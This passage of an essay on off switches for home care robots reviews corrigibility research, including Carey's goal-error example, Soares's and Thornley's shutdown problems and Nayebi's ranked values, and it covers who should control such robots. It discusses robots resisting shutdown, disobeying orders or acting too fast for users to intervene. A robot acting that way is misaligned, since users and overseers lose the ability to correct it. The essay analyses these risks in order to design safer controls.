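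The proof compares what the robot gets from each move. If it acts at once, it gets U, gain or loss. If it waits, the user lets it act when U is a gain and switches it off when U is a loss, which leaves it with 0. Replacing the negative numbers in an average with zeros can't lower the average, so waiting is worth at least as much as acting. Waiting is also worth at least as much as being off, because an average of gains and zeros can't be negative. In symbols, E[max(U, 0)] is at least as large as both E[U] and 0, where E is the average over everything the robot considers possible. Waiting is better than acting by exactly the loss that the robot expects the user to prevent.

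The robot has reason to wait for the user's decision even if it is almost certain that its action is good, as long as her choice carries information about the action. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would have no reason to wait.

In the game, acting without asking and disabling the switch are the same move, but they are rather different in a home. A robot can start making lunch without asking and still stop halfway if its user presses the button. In the model, a robot won't defer when it expects a better result if its user can't stop that particular action. It might get that result by acting too quickly for her to react, without disabling the switch.

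### An example with numbers

Suppose a user has refused her heart pill, and her robot is considering whether to call the nurse. The call is worth +5 to her with probability p, and otherwise −5, because it would upset her for nothing. The robot thinks calling is more likely right than wrong, so p is above one half. If it asks her first, she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not the call would be good for her.

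Ringing at once is worth 5p − 5(1 − p), which equals 5(2p − 1).

If the robot asks, she allows a good call with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Asking is therefore worth 5p(1 − e) − 5(1 − p)e, which simplifies to 5(p − e).

Asking is better than ringing at once only if e is smaller than 1 − p, so the robot defers only if it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

| Robot's confidence that ringing is right | Ring at once | Ask a user who is never wrong | Ask a user who is wrong 20% of the time | Robot defers if her error rate is below |
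|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 30% |
| 90% | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 4.9 | 4.95 | 3.95 | 1% |

A user who is wrong a fifth of the time can stop the less confident robot but not the others. If the robot were completely certain, it would defer only to a user who never made a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which a robot that is certain will disable its switch if the user sometimes makes mistakes.

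Asking is also worthwhile only if it doesn't bother the user too much. With a user who is never wrong, a robot that is 90 per cent sure gains only half a point by asking, so it would do better to ring at once if the interruption annoyed her by more than half a point. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, note that the original theorem holds only if getting the human's feedback carries no penalty.

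Unequal stakes change the thresholds. If a mistake does 20 units of harm instead of 5, as a badly timed lift might, a robot that is 90 per cent sure will tolerate a user error rate of almost 31 per cent instead of 10. If being right does 20 units of good instead of 5, as it might when the robot suspects a stroke, a robot that is 70 per cent sure will tolerate just under 10 per cent instead of 30. The robot becomes more cautious about actions that could do great harm, which is welcome. But it also becomes less willing to defer to the user when it expects to do a lot of good, which is when people are most tempted to be paternalistic.

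Designers can't fix this by making the robot permanently unsure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with too little confidence is less useful, because it can't tell which actions are worth proposing. The more actions it has to choose from, the more usefulness it loses, and a robot that runs a household has many.

### When the robot thinks its user is confused

The theorem no longer guarantees deference once the user can make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. They say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch, because a toddler couldn't understand what was wrong with the car's driving. They add that this argument "clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability".

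That is the right distinction for a user whose hands don't work but whose judgement is sound. But the game gives the robot no way to know which sort of person its user is. The calculation relies on the robot's own estimate of how often she is wrong. If the robot is 90 per cent sure that it should ring the nurse and thinks its user is wrong 15 per cent of the time, it won't defer to her, even if she is really wrong only 5 per cent of the time. When she says no, the robot's confidence falls to about 61 per cent, which still favours ringing. As with refusing orders for her own good, a great deal depends on judging her competence, which robots are badly placed to do.

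Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. This may be reasonable for a healthy adult, who chooses carefully when it matters. But someone with dementia may decide well about lunch and badly about a heart drug. A robot built on this assumption would defer too much to that person's decisions about the drug. If its designers corrected for this by assuming the same high error rate for every decision, the robot would override reasonable choices about lunch too readily.

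*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) replaces the assumption with a more general model that includes the formulas above as a special case. It describes a user who makes mistakes as one who sometimes pursues the exact opposite of her own interests. A designer can then set separate error rates for good and bad actions. Besides these rates, the calculation needs only the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is and the average loss if it isn't.

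Separate error rates matter because people often make one kind of mistake more than the other. A frightened user might say no to everything. She blocks good actions as well as bad ones, so asking her is worth zero and the robot does better to act whenever it thinks an action is probably good. If a user says yes to everything, asking her is worth exactly as much as acting at once, so the robot has no reason to ask. In both cases, the robot learns nothing from her answer. But a person who says no to everything may want the robot to leave her alone, and the model can represent that only if the robot counts being left alone as one of the things she might value.

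Wängberg and colleagues treat the game as one of possible conflict because the robot and the user may disagree about what is good for the user, even though the robot aims only at that good. Paternalism between people arises in the same way.

### Misleading answers

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that even a very small chance of a misleading answer can be enough to stop a robot from deferring. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so Rob is 90 per cent sure she would like it. On average, booking without asking is worth 40, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects her real preference. If her answer misleads Rob more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, booking without asking is better.

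That is much stricter than the 10 per cent in the pill example, though both robots are 90 per cent sure. It is stricter because Rob expects to gain 45 on average if Alice likes the hotel and to lose only 5 if she doesn't.

An answer can mislead a robot even when the user knows what she wants. Neth mentions noise that turns a "yes" into a "no", as well as lies and self-deception. Speech recognition that makes occasional errors with clear speakers could make many more with a user whose speech is slurred after a stroke. By this calculation, the robot would then defer to her less, although she knows what she wants as well as anyone does. A button press is easier to interpret, which is a reason to give her a large button even if the robot understands speech.

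Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. A robot in Rob's position never expects to do worse by hearing Alice's answer, as long as it can ignore the answer afterwards. A care robot might therefore ask its user every morning whether she minds the nurse knowing about her pills, then ring the nurse whatever she says, so she would be consulted but have no control. Neth notes, however, that a robot designed to give extra weight to the worst case may sometimes do better by its own standards if it avoids evidence that could mislead it.

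The off-switch game is appealing because designers don't have to specify the user's preferences correctly. The robot will let her correct it. Neth replies that designers must still specify the robot's initial beliefs about those preferences, which is presumably just as hard. If those beliefs are strange enough, the robot may listen to its user's objection and carry on anyway.

This objection seems right that uncertainty can't guarantee that the robot will defer. Uncertainty is still useful, since a robot that is 70 per cent sure will defer to more people than one that is 99 per cent sure.

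### Should the robot simply obey?

One response is to have the robot do what its user says without calculating anything. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows a drawback of this approach. In its model, the user gives an order at every step, and the robot either follows it or acts on its estimate of what she would prefer, based on her orders so far. If she sometimes gives orders that don't serve her own preferences, a robot with a correct model of her does better on average than one that always obeys. The worse her orders are, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, though it also takes longer to learn what she wants.

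A robot that serves its user obeys her less as it learns what she wants, until it follows only the orders it would have chosen for her anyway. It might do as it was told in January but argue with her in June. If its model of her is right, she gets more of what she wants, but if the model is wrong, she gradually loses control of the robot, perhaps without noticing.

Milli and colleagues therefore tested what happens when the robot's model of the user's values is wrong. A robot whose model leaves out things the user cares about obeys her less than it should, and can do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Suppose a designer includes health, safety and comfort but not the pleasure of smoking. However the robot weighs those three, a cigarette is never the best choice, so it treats an order for one as a mistake from the first day. The Utilibot, which counted only health and wellbeing, could have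 had this problem. Including things the user doesn't care about is much less harmful than leaving out things she does, because the robot gradually learns to ignore the irrelevant ones and is more obedient in the meantime.

The researchers also suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while it checks whether the orders fit its model. If they don't, the robot goes on obeying. In their simulations, a trial of ten orders prevented the worst effects of a model with gaps. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey but for now should err on the side of obedience.

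That advice is sensible for orders about lunch or television. The case for erring on the side of obedience is stronger for orders to stop, because obeying them is usually safer than obeying orders to do something, provided the robot has a safe way to stop.

### When the mistake is in the robot's goal

People need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake, and that mistake may be in the software that is supposed to make the robot defer. The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot is already trying to serve its user, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes achieving that as a difficult open problem in itself.

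*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a robot can ignore an order to shut down. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the approach behind the off-switch game, a robot learns what a person values while trying to provide it. In the example, there is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers have put a plus sign where there should be a minus sign in the robot's goal, and the robot doesn't know that this could have happened. In half of those cases, or 5 per cent of the time, it ignores the order and does 50 points of damage. That is an average loss of 2.5 points, and the robot can gain at most 2, so the human is better off without the robot whatever they do.

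A care robot might have such an error if its software counted agitation as enjoyment. It would then treat its user's shouting as evidence that the exercises were going well. It could be very unsure which exercises she preferred, but that uncertainty wouldn't make it let her switch it off. Soares and colleagues described a similar case two years earlier. A machine that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would try to find out. It would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people.

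The trial period that Milli and colleagues recommend may not catch such an error. Carey imagines a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. If its user chose the good one every day, the robot would count all its predictions as correct, and it could then do the bad one as soon as the trial was over. If the action it failed to recognise was shutting down, it would permanently ignore orders to shut down.

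Carey then has the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down when told to. The human can now stop a faulty robot before it does any damage, and the robot is worth 0.9 points on average. The benefit disappears if the robot can find a route around the point where the human could stop it. Carey concludes that the shutdown mechanism should be a small, simple module that engineers can check thoroughly and that works even if there are serious errors elsewhere. The robot should also have no reason to remove, damage or ignore the mechanism.

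### When the robot knows something its user doesn't

In the original game, the user knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and find that a robot may have reason to act without asking even if its user is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

They use the example of an assistant that has some code for deleting files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

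| Computer | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. The best she can do is say no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, which earns 1 point on average. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, and she answers as before, the average rises to 1.75. She still prevents the worst outcome, running new code on version 1.0, by saying no.

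A care robot and its user often know different things. The robot may have a week of heart readings, while only the user knows that she feels sick. Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always defer to her without any loss if she knows everything relevant that it has observed, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. Often that would take only a sentence, such as "your heart has been beating irregularly since Tuesday". The robot could give her the facts before asking whether to ring the nurse, which also shows her more respect.

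Giving the person more of the facts, but not all of them, can lead the assistant to consult her less. In one variant, when she sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to ask about both kinds of code. When she sees the full number, the best plan is for it to ask about only one. The average result improves from 1 to about 1.33, but she makes fewer of the decisions. Garber and colleagues found similar effects from letting the robot say a little more, and even from giving the robot less information.

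These carefully chosen examples show that the best result for a user may not be one that leaves her in control of the robot, but they don't show that better-informed users usually lose control. A designer who values control for its own sake, or who wants to rely on what robots learn about their users, has to build in that control separately. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot of this kind will shut down whenever an attentive user would ask it to, but only under several conditions, including that the robot knows everything she has observed and that she never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. Few homes will meet both of these conditions.

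### Making shutdown a fixed rule

The alternative is a rule that the robot shuts down when told to, no matter what it calculates about its user's interests or her state of mind. Soares and colleagues set out what such a robot would have to do:

- shut down when someone presses the button
- not prevent anyone from pressing it
- not press the button itself or get somebody else to press it
- make sure that any other machine or program it sets up also obeys shutdown orders
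- otherwise do its job

The requirement not to cause a shutdown matters for a robot that works by collecting points. Suppose the robot expects to earn 10 points from the rest of the day's work. If shutting down earns it only 2, it can gain by keeping people away from the button, but if shutting down earns it 20, it can gain by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening its user. Soares and colleagues warn that a machine like this might deliberately do harm so that people would turn it off.

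Setting the reward at exactly 10 removes both incentives, but it leaves the robot indifferent to the button, with no reason to keep it working. Carey shows that a tiny advantage can then decide what the robot does. If the quickest way to clean kept the robot out of its user's reach all morning, the robot would clean that way and the user couldn't stop it.

Designers could instead add penalties for blocking the button or deceiving people about it. Soares and colleagues don't think this is enough, because a capable machine that still gains by staying on would look for actions that have the same effect but fall outside the definitions of blocking and deceiving. They compare the penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, when it would be better to redesign the toaster.

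In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves that machines that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to get their off switch pressed or keep it from being pressed, even if that means giving up something else they value. The more weight a machine gives to the future, the more it will give up. This is a problem for care robots, which should plan beyond today. A robot that aims to keep its user walking for the next five years loses more when she turns it off than one that only has to help her for an afternoon.

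The more recent *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a robot five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights are so far apart that no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. In the nurse example, suppose the value of the call is limited to between −5 and 5 points. If the robot loses more than 10 points for bypassing its user, it will ask her first, however sure it is about the call and however confused it thinks she is. Nayebi proves that this also holds when the robot has private information. The proof requires a limit on the task's value, because otherwise a large enough estimate could outweigh any penalty.

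*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for something similar. "Non-Archimedean" means that some values outrank others so completely that no amount of the lower value can make up for losing some of the higher one. As the title suggests, a designer can combine such a ranking with uncertainty about what the user wants.

A strict ranking has its own difficulties. The robot in Nayebi's basic model always waits for a person's decision, but a user who is asleep or unconscious can't give one, so designers would have to decide what the robot does when nobody answers. Nayebi also shows that a robot can obey every shutdown order and still do more harm than good. Nayebi's proof that the user benefits overall assumes that the user switches the robot off whenever she should expect its action to do more harm than being off would, and that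 being off does no harm on average. A user with dementia may not meet the first condition, and a robot holding someone in the air doesn't meet the second.

The proofs also assume that the robot has exactly the goals as written. A real robot would have to learn those goals, and Nayebi shows that small errors in learning lead to a small chance of failure. If someone has tampered with the robot, no general method can determine whether it will ever break the rules, although inspectors can check its behaviour over a limited period.

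Cullen and colleagues train software to be neutral about how long it keeps running. Thorstad objects that this makes the software less useful. In a simple game where it can collect more coins by playing longer, it chooses the short game as often as the long one, however many coins it misses. A care robot trained this way might have no particular reason to charge its battery before a night of listening for falls.

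Thorstad also questions whether shutdown is as hard as these proofs suggest. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to stop likewise changes a robot's situation, because it suggests that something may be wrong. The off-switch game relies on the same reasoning and has the same weakness, since a robot that thinks its user is confused will learn little from her request. Thorstad's stronger point is that a robot could value doing as people ask for its own sake, as the dog perhaps does, and then it wouldn't matter whether the request was well informed. But a robot that valued this enough to stop every time would be very close to following a fixed rule.

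Under such a rule, the robot will sometimes stop when it shouldn't. In the example of the nurse, a robot that is rightly 90 per cent sure loses half a point by deferring to a user who is wrong a fifth of the time. If the robot is overconfident and ringing is no more likely to be right than wrong, deferring to the same user gains 1.5 points. With these numbers, always deferring is better if the robot is overconfident in this way more than a quarter of the time. Nobody knows how often care robots will be overconfident, and the robot can't judge this itself.

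A robot can be required to obey its off switch without having to obey every other order. It could ring for help after a bad fall even though its user had told it not to, as most people in the ACCOMPANY focus groups wanted. It would still shut down if he pressed the switch, and it shouldn't move out of his reach to finish the call.

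## Who should be able to overrule the robot or switch it off?

If a robot always shuts down when someone presses its off switch, a controlling relative can turn it off as easily as its user can, so designers also have to decide who can use the switch. They can give different people different powers over the robot. A visitor may have good reason to stop a moving arm, but should not read the robot's records or decide when it starts again.

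### What users and carers say they want

The user has the strongest claim to control. The robot is in her home, sees her undressed and may support her weight, and she is usually the first to know if it is hurting her. Control protects her from the robot and from anyone who uses it to harm her, but it also lets her switch off a robot she may need an hour later.

Older people seem to want control and a safeguard against that mistake. Tobis, Piasek-Skupna and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, introduced 48 older adults and 53 professional caregivers in Poland to TIAGo, a wheeled humanoid robot. The participants tried it in groups for 60 to 90 minutes, then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Tobis, Neumann-Podczaska and colleagues (2021), in *UNRAQ*, had already given the same questionnaire to 720 people,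 who saw only a picture of a robot.

| Statement | Older adults (2023) | Caregivers (2023) | Share who agreed (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user should control the robot | 4.6 | 4.2 | 76.4% |
| She should be able to switch it off for privacy or visits | 4.5 | 4.3 | 76.7% |
| After she switches it off, it should reactivate itself after a time | 4.6 | 4.2 | 83.8% |
| She should be able to disable functions she doesn't want | 4.6 | 4.2 | 76.2% |
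| She should be able to send it to its dock and keep it there | 4.5 | 4.3 | 74.0% |

In the 2023 study, caregivers also agreed with every statement here, but less strongly than the other group. The difference was significant for every statement except the one about the dock. In the larger survey, more people wanted the robot to turn itself back on than wanted the user to be able to turn it off. Support for reactivation was highest among people aged 60 and over, at 89.4 per cent. The 2021 paper suggests that people fear a user whose memory fails may forget that the robot is off.

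These figures are a rough guide at best. The 2023 study used a convenience sample, made up of whoever was available and interested. The older adults attended day care units, and the caregivers included final-year students. The researchers reported no test of the participants' memory, although *Robots in Eldercare* (2022) had included one for people in care institutions, so the scores can't show what users with dementia want. The older adults also scored most of the questionnaire higher than the caregivers did, including the statement that the robot may tell relatives about their health problems, so some of their apparent wish for control may be enthusiasm for the robot.

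The statement about reactivation included a justification, "so that it is not forgotten in off mode", but left out how long the robot would wait and whether the user could stop it from coming back on. Nobody in either study had lived with the robot, and people who liked the idea of reactivation might like it less after the robot had woken them at night. *From Technical Performance to Assistive Validity*, a 2026 review, found only partial support for using the questionnaire to predict longer-term experience.

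### A robot that turns itself back on

A robot with two controls could satisfy both the wish for an off switch and the wish for reactivation. A woman who wants privacy while her friends visit needs a temporary pause. She could set it for two hours, see on the screen when the robot will return, and extend the pause if her friends stay for supper. Draper and Sorell similarly suggest letting the user interrupt monitoring for short or clearly defined periods.

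If a woman stops the robot because its arm jerked, it needs to stay stopped until somebody resets it by hand, as after any emergency stop. The timer should therefore be on the privacy button, not the emergency stop.

A simple timer should end the pause, not the software that plans the robot's day. If that software could end the pause when it calculated that the user had gone without help for long enough, it could override her decision whenever it conflicted with the software's plan. The robot's functions also don't all need to resume at once. The robot could start listening for falls again after two hours but leave its camera and arms off until she asked for them.

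### Relatives and owners

A relative may notice that the robot's reminders upset the user, or that it has started bumping into her chair. But relatives who disapprove of how she lives could also use the off switch to act on that disapproval.

A man who can't use his hands might smoke with the help of a robot arm on his wheelchair. If his brother switches the arm off because he hates the smoking, that is much closer to holding the man's arms down than to turning off a television. But if the arm was about to press the cigarette into somebody's face, the brother would be right to stop it. The brother therefore needs an emergency stop, and the man needs a reset he can operate himself, perhaps with his head, so that his brother can't keep the arm off over a disagreement.

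Relatives can also control a robot less visibly, through its settings. In the ACCOMPANY focus groups, some older people said that the user should take part in programming the robot, as Draper, Sorell and colleagues report in *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*. One Dutch participant said that a daughter shouldn't be allowed to program her father's robot against his wishes. Still, the groups generally thought the user should negotiate the programming with her family and carers, and they accepted that her wishes might sometimes be overruled.

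An owner such as a hospital or council can arrange repairs and withdraw a faulty model. Many participants also thought it reasonable for whoever paid for the robot to take it away from a user who wouldn't cooperate with it. But that doesn't entitle the owner to switch the robot off as soon as a user skips her exercises. Draper and Sorell would first let her see the evidence that she hasn't cooperated, which might persuade her to cooperate more or show that the original agreement was a bad one.

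### Professional carers and the question of blame

A nurse may recognise a wrong dose or a worn part that the user would miss. But nurses and other carers also have an interest in limiting their workload and protecting their reputation.

The 2023 Polish study cites earlier research as finding disagreement among informal and professional caregivers about whether older people should be in charge of the robot. Bedaf and colleagues, whom it cites, found less disagreement. Most of the professionals wanted older people to control their own lives, and only some could imagine cases, usually involving safety, in which the robot should act against the user's wishes. In the 2021 survey, 68.8 per cent of people who cared for an older person thought the user should be able to send the robot to its dock and keep it there, compared with 78.5 per cent of other respondents.

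A user may be formally in charge of the robot and still have little choice about how to set it, because carers can make their support depend on the settings. In one of the British focus groups, a professional would have told Louis, the man who kept falling, that he had to accept the fall alert or "we can't support you staying at home any more".

Some carers want control because they expect to be blamed if something goes wrong. In *Granny and the robots*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2012) ask who should be held responsible when a robot obeys an older person and someone is injured. They imagine a user in an exoskeleton, a powered suit that moves with the body, who kicks a nurse, but they don't settle whether the user or the suit is to blame.

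Responsibility seems to depend on what went wrong. If the user meant to kick the nurse and the suit moved as she intended, she is as responsible as she would be without it. If she shifted her foot and the suit turned that into a kick, the manufacturer is probably at fault. If she had dementia and nobody had limited the suit's force, the people who put her in it should have to justify that decision. A record of her movements and the suit's would help to tell these cases apart. Settling liability in advance would also give carers one less reason to take control away from users.

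Sharkey and Sharkey suggest that some form of driving test might be appropriate. This makes sense for a suit that can injure a nurse, but people shouldn't have to pass a test to refuse a reminder.

### Silenced alarms and disabled monitors

Suppose a woman with dementia falls at night and her robot sounds an alarm. The noise frightens her, so she presses the button that stops it. She wants quiet, but she may still want someone to come. The button should therefore silence the alarm without cancelling the call for help. The robot can cancel the call if she gets up and walks back to bed, but it should go ahead with the call if she is still on the floor after the agreed time.

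Sharkey and Sharkey describe a smart home, with no robot, that gave a man with dementia this kind of partial control. The cooker and taps turned themselves off if he left them on too long, but he could override this. If he went near the front door at night, a recording of his daughter encouraged him to go back to bed. If he went out anyway, the system alerted staff in the building. His sleep and continence improved. The designers had studied his habits in detail and consulted his daughter and care workers, which few families could afford. But applying the same principle needn't be expensive. Someone can have the last word about a tap or a door as long as another person finds out when he might be in danger.

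A monitor can also protect the user from the people around her, which gives an abuser a reason to disable it. Draper and Sorell worry that a carer might force a user to turn off the monitoring to hide poor care. They cite a survey in which 2.6 per cent of people aged 66 and over in private households said that a relative, close friend or care worker had mistreated them in the past year. They argue that a user who can disable the monitor might be no worse off than if she had never had a robot. That holds only if nobody has come to rely on the monitor. For example, a daughter who used to visit every evening may have stopped because she thinks the robot is monitoring her mother.

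The robot could notify someone outside the home whenever the monitor is switched off. But in some homes, an abuser uses the monitor to watch his victim, and if he receives the notices, he learns every time the victim tries to get out of his sight. The user should therefore choose who gets them, in a private conversation with somebody from outside the family. Making each pause expire also helps a little, because an abuser who wants the monitor off would have to keep renewing the pause, and each gap would appear in the record.

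### People who control the robot from elsewhere

Some home robots, such as NEO, a humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X, have operators outside the home. In July, Mielnik wrote in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) that human operators would steer NEO at first, which raised doubts about privacy. By October, NEO was on sale and an operator in a virtual-reality headset was still controlling it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026).

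An operator can deal with a spilled drink that the software doesn't recognise, and can stop the robot when it makes a mistake. But the operator can also look round the flat while the user is in the bath. Sharkey and Sharkey think the user might want a remotely controlled robot to do the equivalent of knocking and waiting to be invited in.

*Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compared remote operation with other ways of running a household robot. Twenty-one people imagined using four versions of a Stretch, an earlier model of the robot that prompts Brian Marquis to drink. For each version, they rated six statements about matters such as control, free will and responsibility on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the averages.

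| Version of the robot | Score from the model |
|---|---|
| The user drives it by remote control | 3.4 |
| It acts by itself after learning from the user's demonstrations | 2.5 |
| It acts by itself as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
| A professional drives it from elsewhere | 1.4 |

The gap between the last two was not significant. Involving an outsider lowered the score by about 2 points, while letting the robot act by itself lowered it by 0.9. Trust made a large difference, raising the score to 2.6 for someone who trusted the remote professional.

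All four versions had the same on-off switch, and the professional could log in whenever the robot was on. The switch was evidently not enough to make people feel in control when a stranger was driving the robot.

Participants' preferences also depended on the task. For watering plants and fetching the post, they mostly chose a robot that acted by itself, especially one they had taught. More than a third had security or trust concerns about these chores, such as a stranger seeing their parcels and address. For bringing prescribed medicine or making a snack for a child with allergies, they overwhelmingly wanted to operate the robot themselves.

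All participants were between 18 and 34, and none used the robots for the study. Driving a robot to the medicine cabinet may appeal less to somebody with a tremor, and even some of these young people doubted they could do it well. Teaching the robot might suit a person with a tremor better, if she could do it. Yang and colleagues say researchers should next ask people with physical disabilities.

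### Remote shutdown

A company whose staff can operate a robot remotely can also stop it remotely. This is valuable when a fault affects many homes, because no user can stop the robots in other people's homes. If a software update made grippers close too hard, the manufacturer might notice the pattern after ten complaints and stop thousands of robots before they hurt anyone else.

A remote shutdown command could stop a robot while it was holding somebody above a bed. A company that charges a monthly subscription has an obvious reason to want that power, since it could disable a man's robot arm if his bank rejected a payment. An attacker who got hold of the command could disable every robot at once.

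Designers can make a remote stop less dangerous by having the robot put its user down first, keep its emergency call function working and tell her why it has stopped. Contracts or the law would have to forbid the company from using a remote stop to collect debts. The company also shouldn't be able to turn the robot back on remotely, because the user may have switched it off to keep the operator out.

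Bystanders need much less power over the robot than manufacturers, but anybody in the room should be able to stop dangerous movement, because a cleaner or a visiting neighbour may be the first to see a gripper closing on the user's wrist. A child will sometimes press the button for fun. This is just a nuisance if the fall alarm keeps running and the user can reset the robot, whereas a button that only registered people could use might leave the user with a broken wrist.

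### Controls that do less than an off switch

People often want to stop one thing the robot is doing without switching it off. If the robot is bringing the wrong cup, the user only needs to cancel that action. If the phone rings during her exercises, she needs to pause them. She may want the camera off while she dresses but still want reminders about her pills. If the robot is in her way, she can send it to its dock, where it charges and may still detect a fall.

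The smaller controls can have effects she doesn't expect, though. A docked robot may still be listening, so sending it away gives her less privacy than she might think. Turning off the camera may also turn off fall detection, and the robot should warn her when she does this. Cancelling an action halfway can leave a pan on a hot stove.

Many controls would make the robot harder to manage. Older adults in the 2023 study gave an average of only 2.5 to the statement that older people can manage the robot. With a menu of 40 settings, whoever understood the menu would end up in control, and that would often be a relative. A few large controls for stopping the robot, sending it away and covering its camera would serve most users better. Somebody could go through the other settings with the user when the robot arrives and again a few weeks later.

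### Dividing the authority

One way to divide control is by role. The user gives the orders, a nurse manages the medicine schedule, relatives receive emergency calls and the manufacturer repairs the software. Many people in the focus groups already distinguished between roles. They were willing to let health professionals see the robot's data but worried about relatives seeing it. One participant said that Louis's daughters-in-law should hear about falls he couldn't get up from, but not about his personal life.

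Assigning control by role is easy to explain, but one woman may be the user's daughter, the user's paid carer and the robot's owner. A role also doesn't make someone trustworthy, since a son who hits his mother may well be her next of kin.

Dividing control by task avoids some of this because it limits what any one person can do. The user would decide about whisky, visitors and the camera. Only a doctor or pharmacist could change a dose, and nobody in the home could raise the limit on the gripper's force. If a robot and a carer lift the user together, the user or the carer could get hurt, so the lift should start only when both agree, and either should be able to stop it.

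Neither method deals well with a user who is losing the ability to decide. The best guide may be an instruction she gave earlier. Draper and Sorell want an agreement in place before the robot arrives. It would explain what the robot can do, record which functions she wants and let her veto sharing data with particular people. She could add instructions for later, such as "if I become confused, don't let me cancel the fall alarm". The robot would then follow her judgement instead of her son's.

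But she would be writing this before she knew what it was like to live with the robot or with dementia, and two years later the alarm she asked for might terrify her. She might also have signed under pressure, perhaps to stay out of a care home.

An advance instruction can reasonably allow the robot to call for help over her objections, since the call does her little harm and she chose it when she understood the risk. It shouldn't allow the robot to keep holding her once she is safely supported and tells it to let go, because she is frightened now, even if she signed the instruction earlier, and the robot can't tell whether she is also in pain. If she needs lifting and won't let the robot do it, a person has to come and lift her.

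## How does dependence on a robot change what the off switch is worth?

A woman who won't let her robot lift her needs a person to do it. If nobody can come before Thursday, she can still switch the robot off, but she will then be in bed until Thursday. The same switch gives far more protection to a neighbour who has a sister across the road who can help.

### The price of using the switch

One argument is that an off switch protects only people who can manage without the robot's help. Switching the robot off ends both the harm it is doing and its help. A sensible user will leave it off only if the harm is worse than doing without the help, so the more she depends on the robot, the more harm she will put up with.

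Suppose a robot's rough handling does its user 6 points of harm a day, but a day stuck in bed without it would do her 10, so she leaves it on. If her sister could fill in, a day without the robot might do her only 2 points of harm, and she would switch it off. The manufacturer may benefit if she has no one to fill in, because it can raise the subscription price a long way before she would rather go without the robot.

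Dependence also affects what a robot can learn from its user. In the off-switch game, having the robot off was worth zero to her, so if she let it carry on, its action was probably good for her. If having it off is worth −10 to her, she will put up with any action worth more than −10. A robot that still took her tolerance as approval would conclude that she liked the rough handling.

The argument is much weaker for brief stops. If a feeding arm is about to hit a man's teeth, he can stop it and restart it ten seconds later, losing almost nothing. An emergency stop is therefore valuable even to someone who couldn't manage a day without the robot, as long as he or someone nearby can restart it.

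### No other way to eat or move

A user is bodily dependent on a robot if she has no other way to meet a physical need, such as eating or getting to the toilet. An off switch protects her from sudden danger, but it doesn't protect her from months of hurried meals if she can't eat without the robot.

Fixed limits help more with the meals, because she benefits from them without giving anything up. A limit on the arm's speed protects her every time she eats. Rules that let the robot refuse her are riskier, since she can't get the food any other way.

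She needs another way to eat when the robot is off, such as a carer who can come at short notice, a spare arm, or equipment that a neighbour can work by hand. Neither built-in rules nor an off switch provides this. Whoever installs the robot could ask how she will eat her next meal if it is off. If nobody has an answer, she can't safely leave it off for long.

There is little evidence on how often people put up with bad treatment from a machine because they depend on it. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) reviews 43 papers about robots in healthcare, education and homes, and lists physical dependency among the concerns. But it excludes physical assistive technologies, which probably include many of the machines people most depend on to eat and move.

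### Depending on people instead

Users may come to depend on a robot instead of on other people, and some would welcome that. Abbo and colleagues count independence from other people as a gain in autonomy, and they include the danger of depending on the robot under the same heading.

People who need a lot of care often have to stay on good terms with those who provide it, whereas a robot can bring breakfast just as promptly to someone in a foul mood. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2020), in *Assistive robots for the social management of health*, note that relationships between carers and the people they care for can be frustrating for both. They also describe a study in which doctors who read about a hypothetical patient were three times more likely to recommend intensive care if the patient sounded upbeat and courageous than if the patient sounded sad and discouraged.

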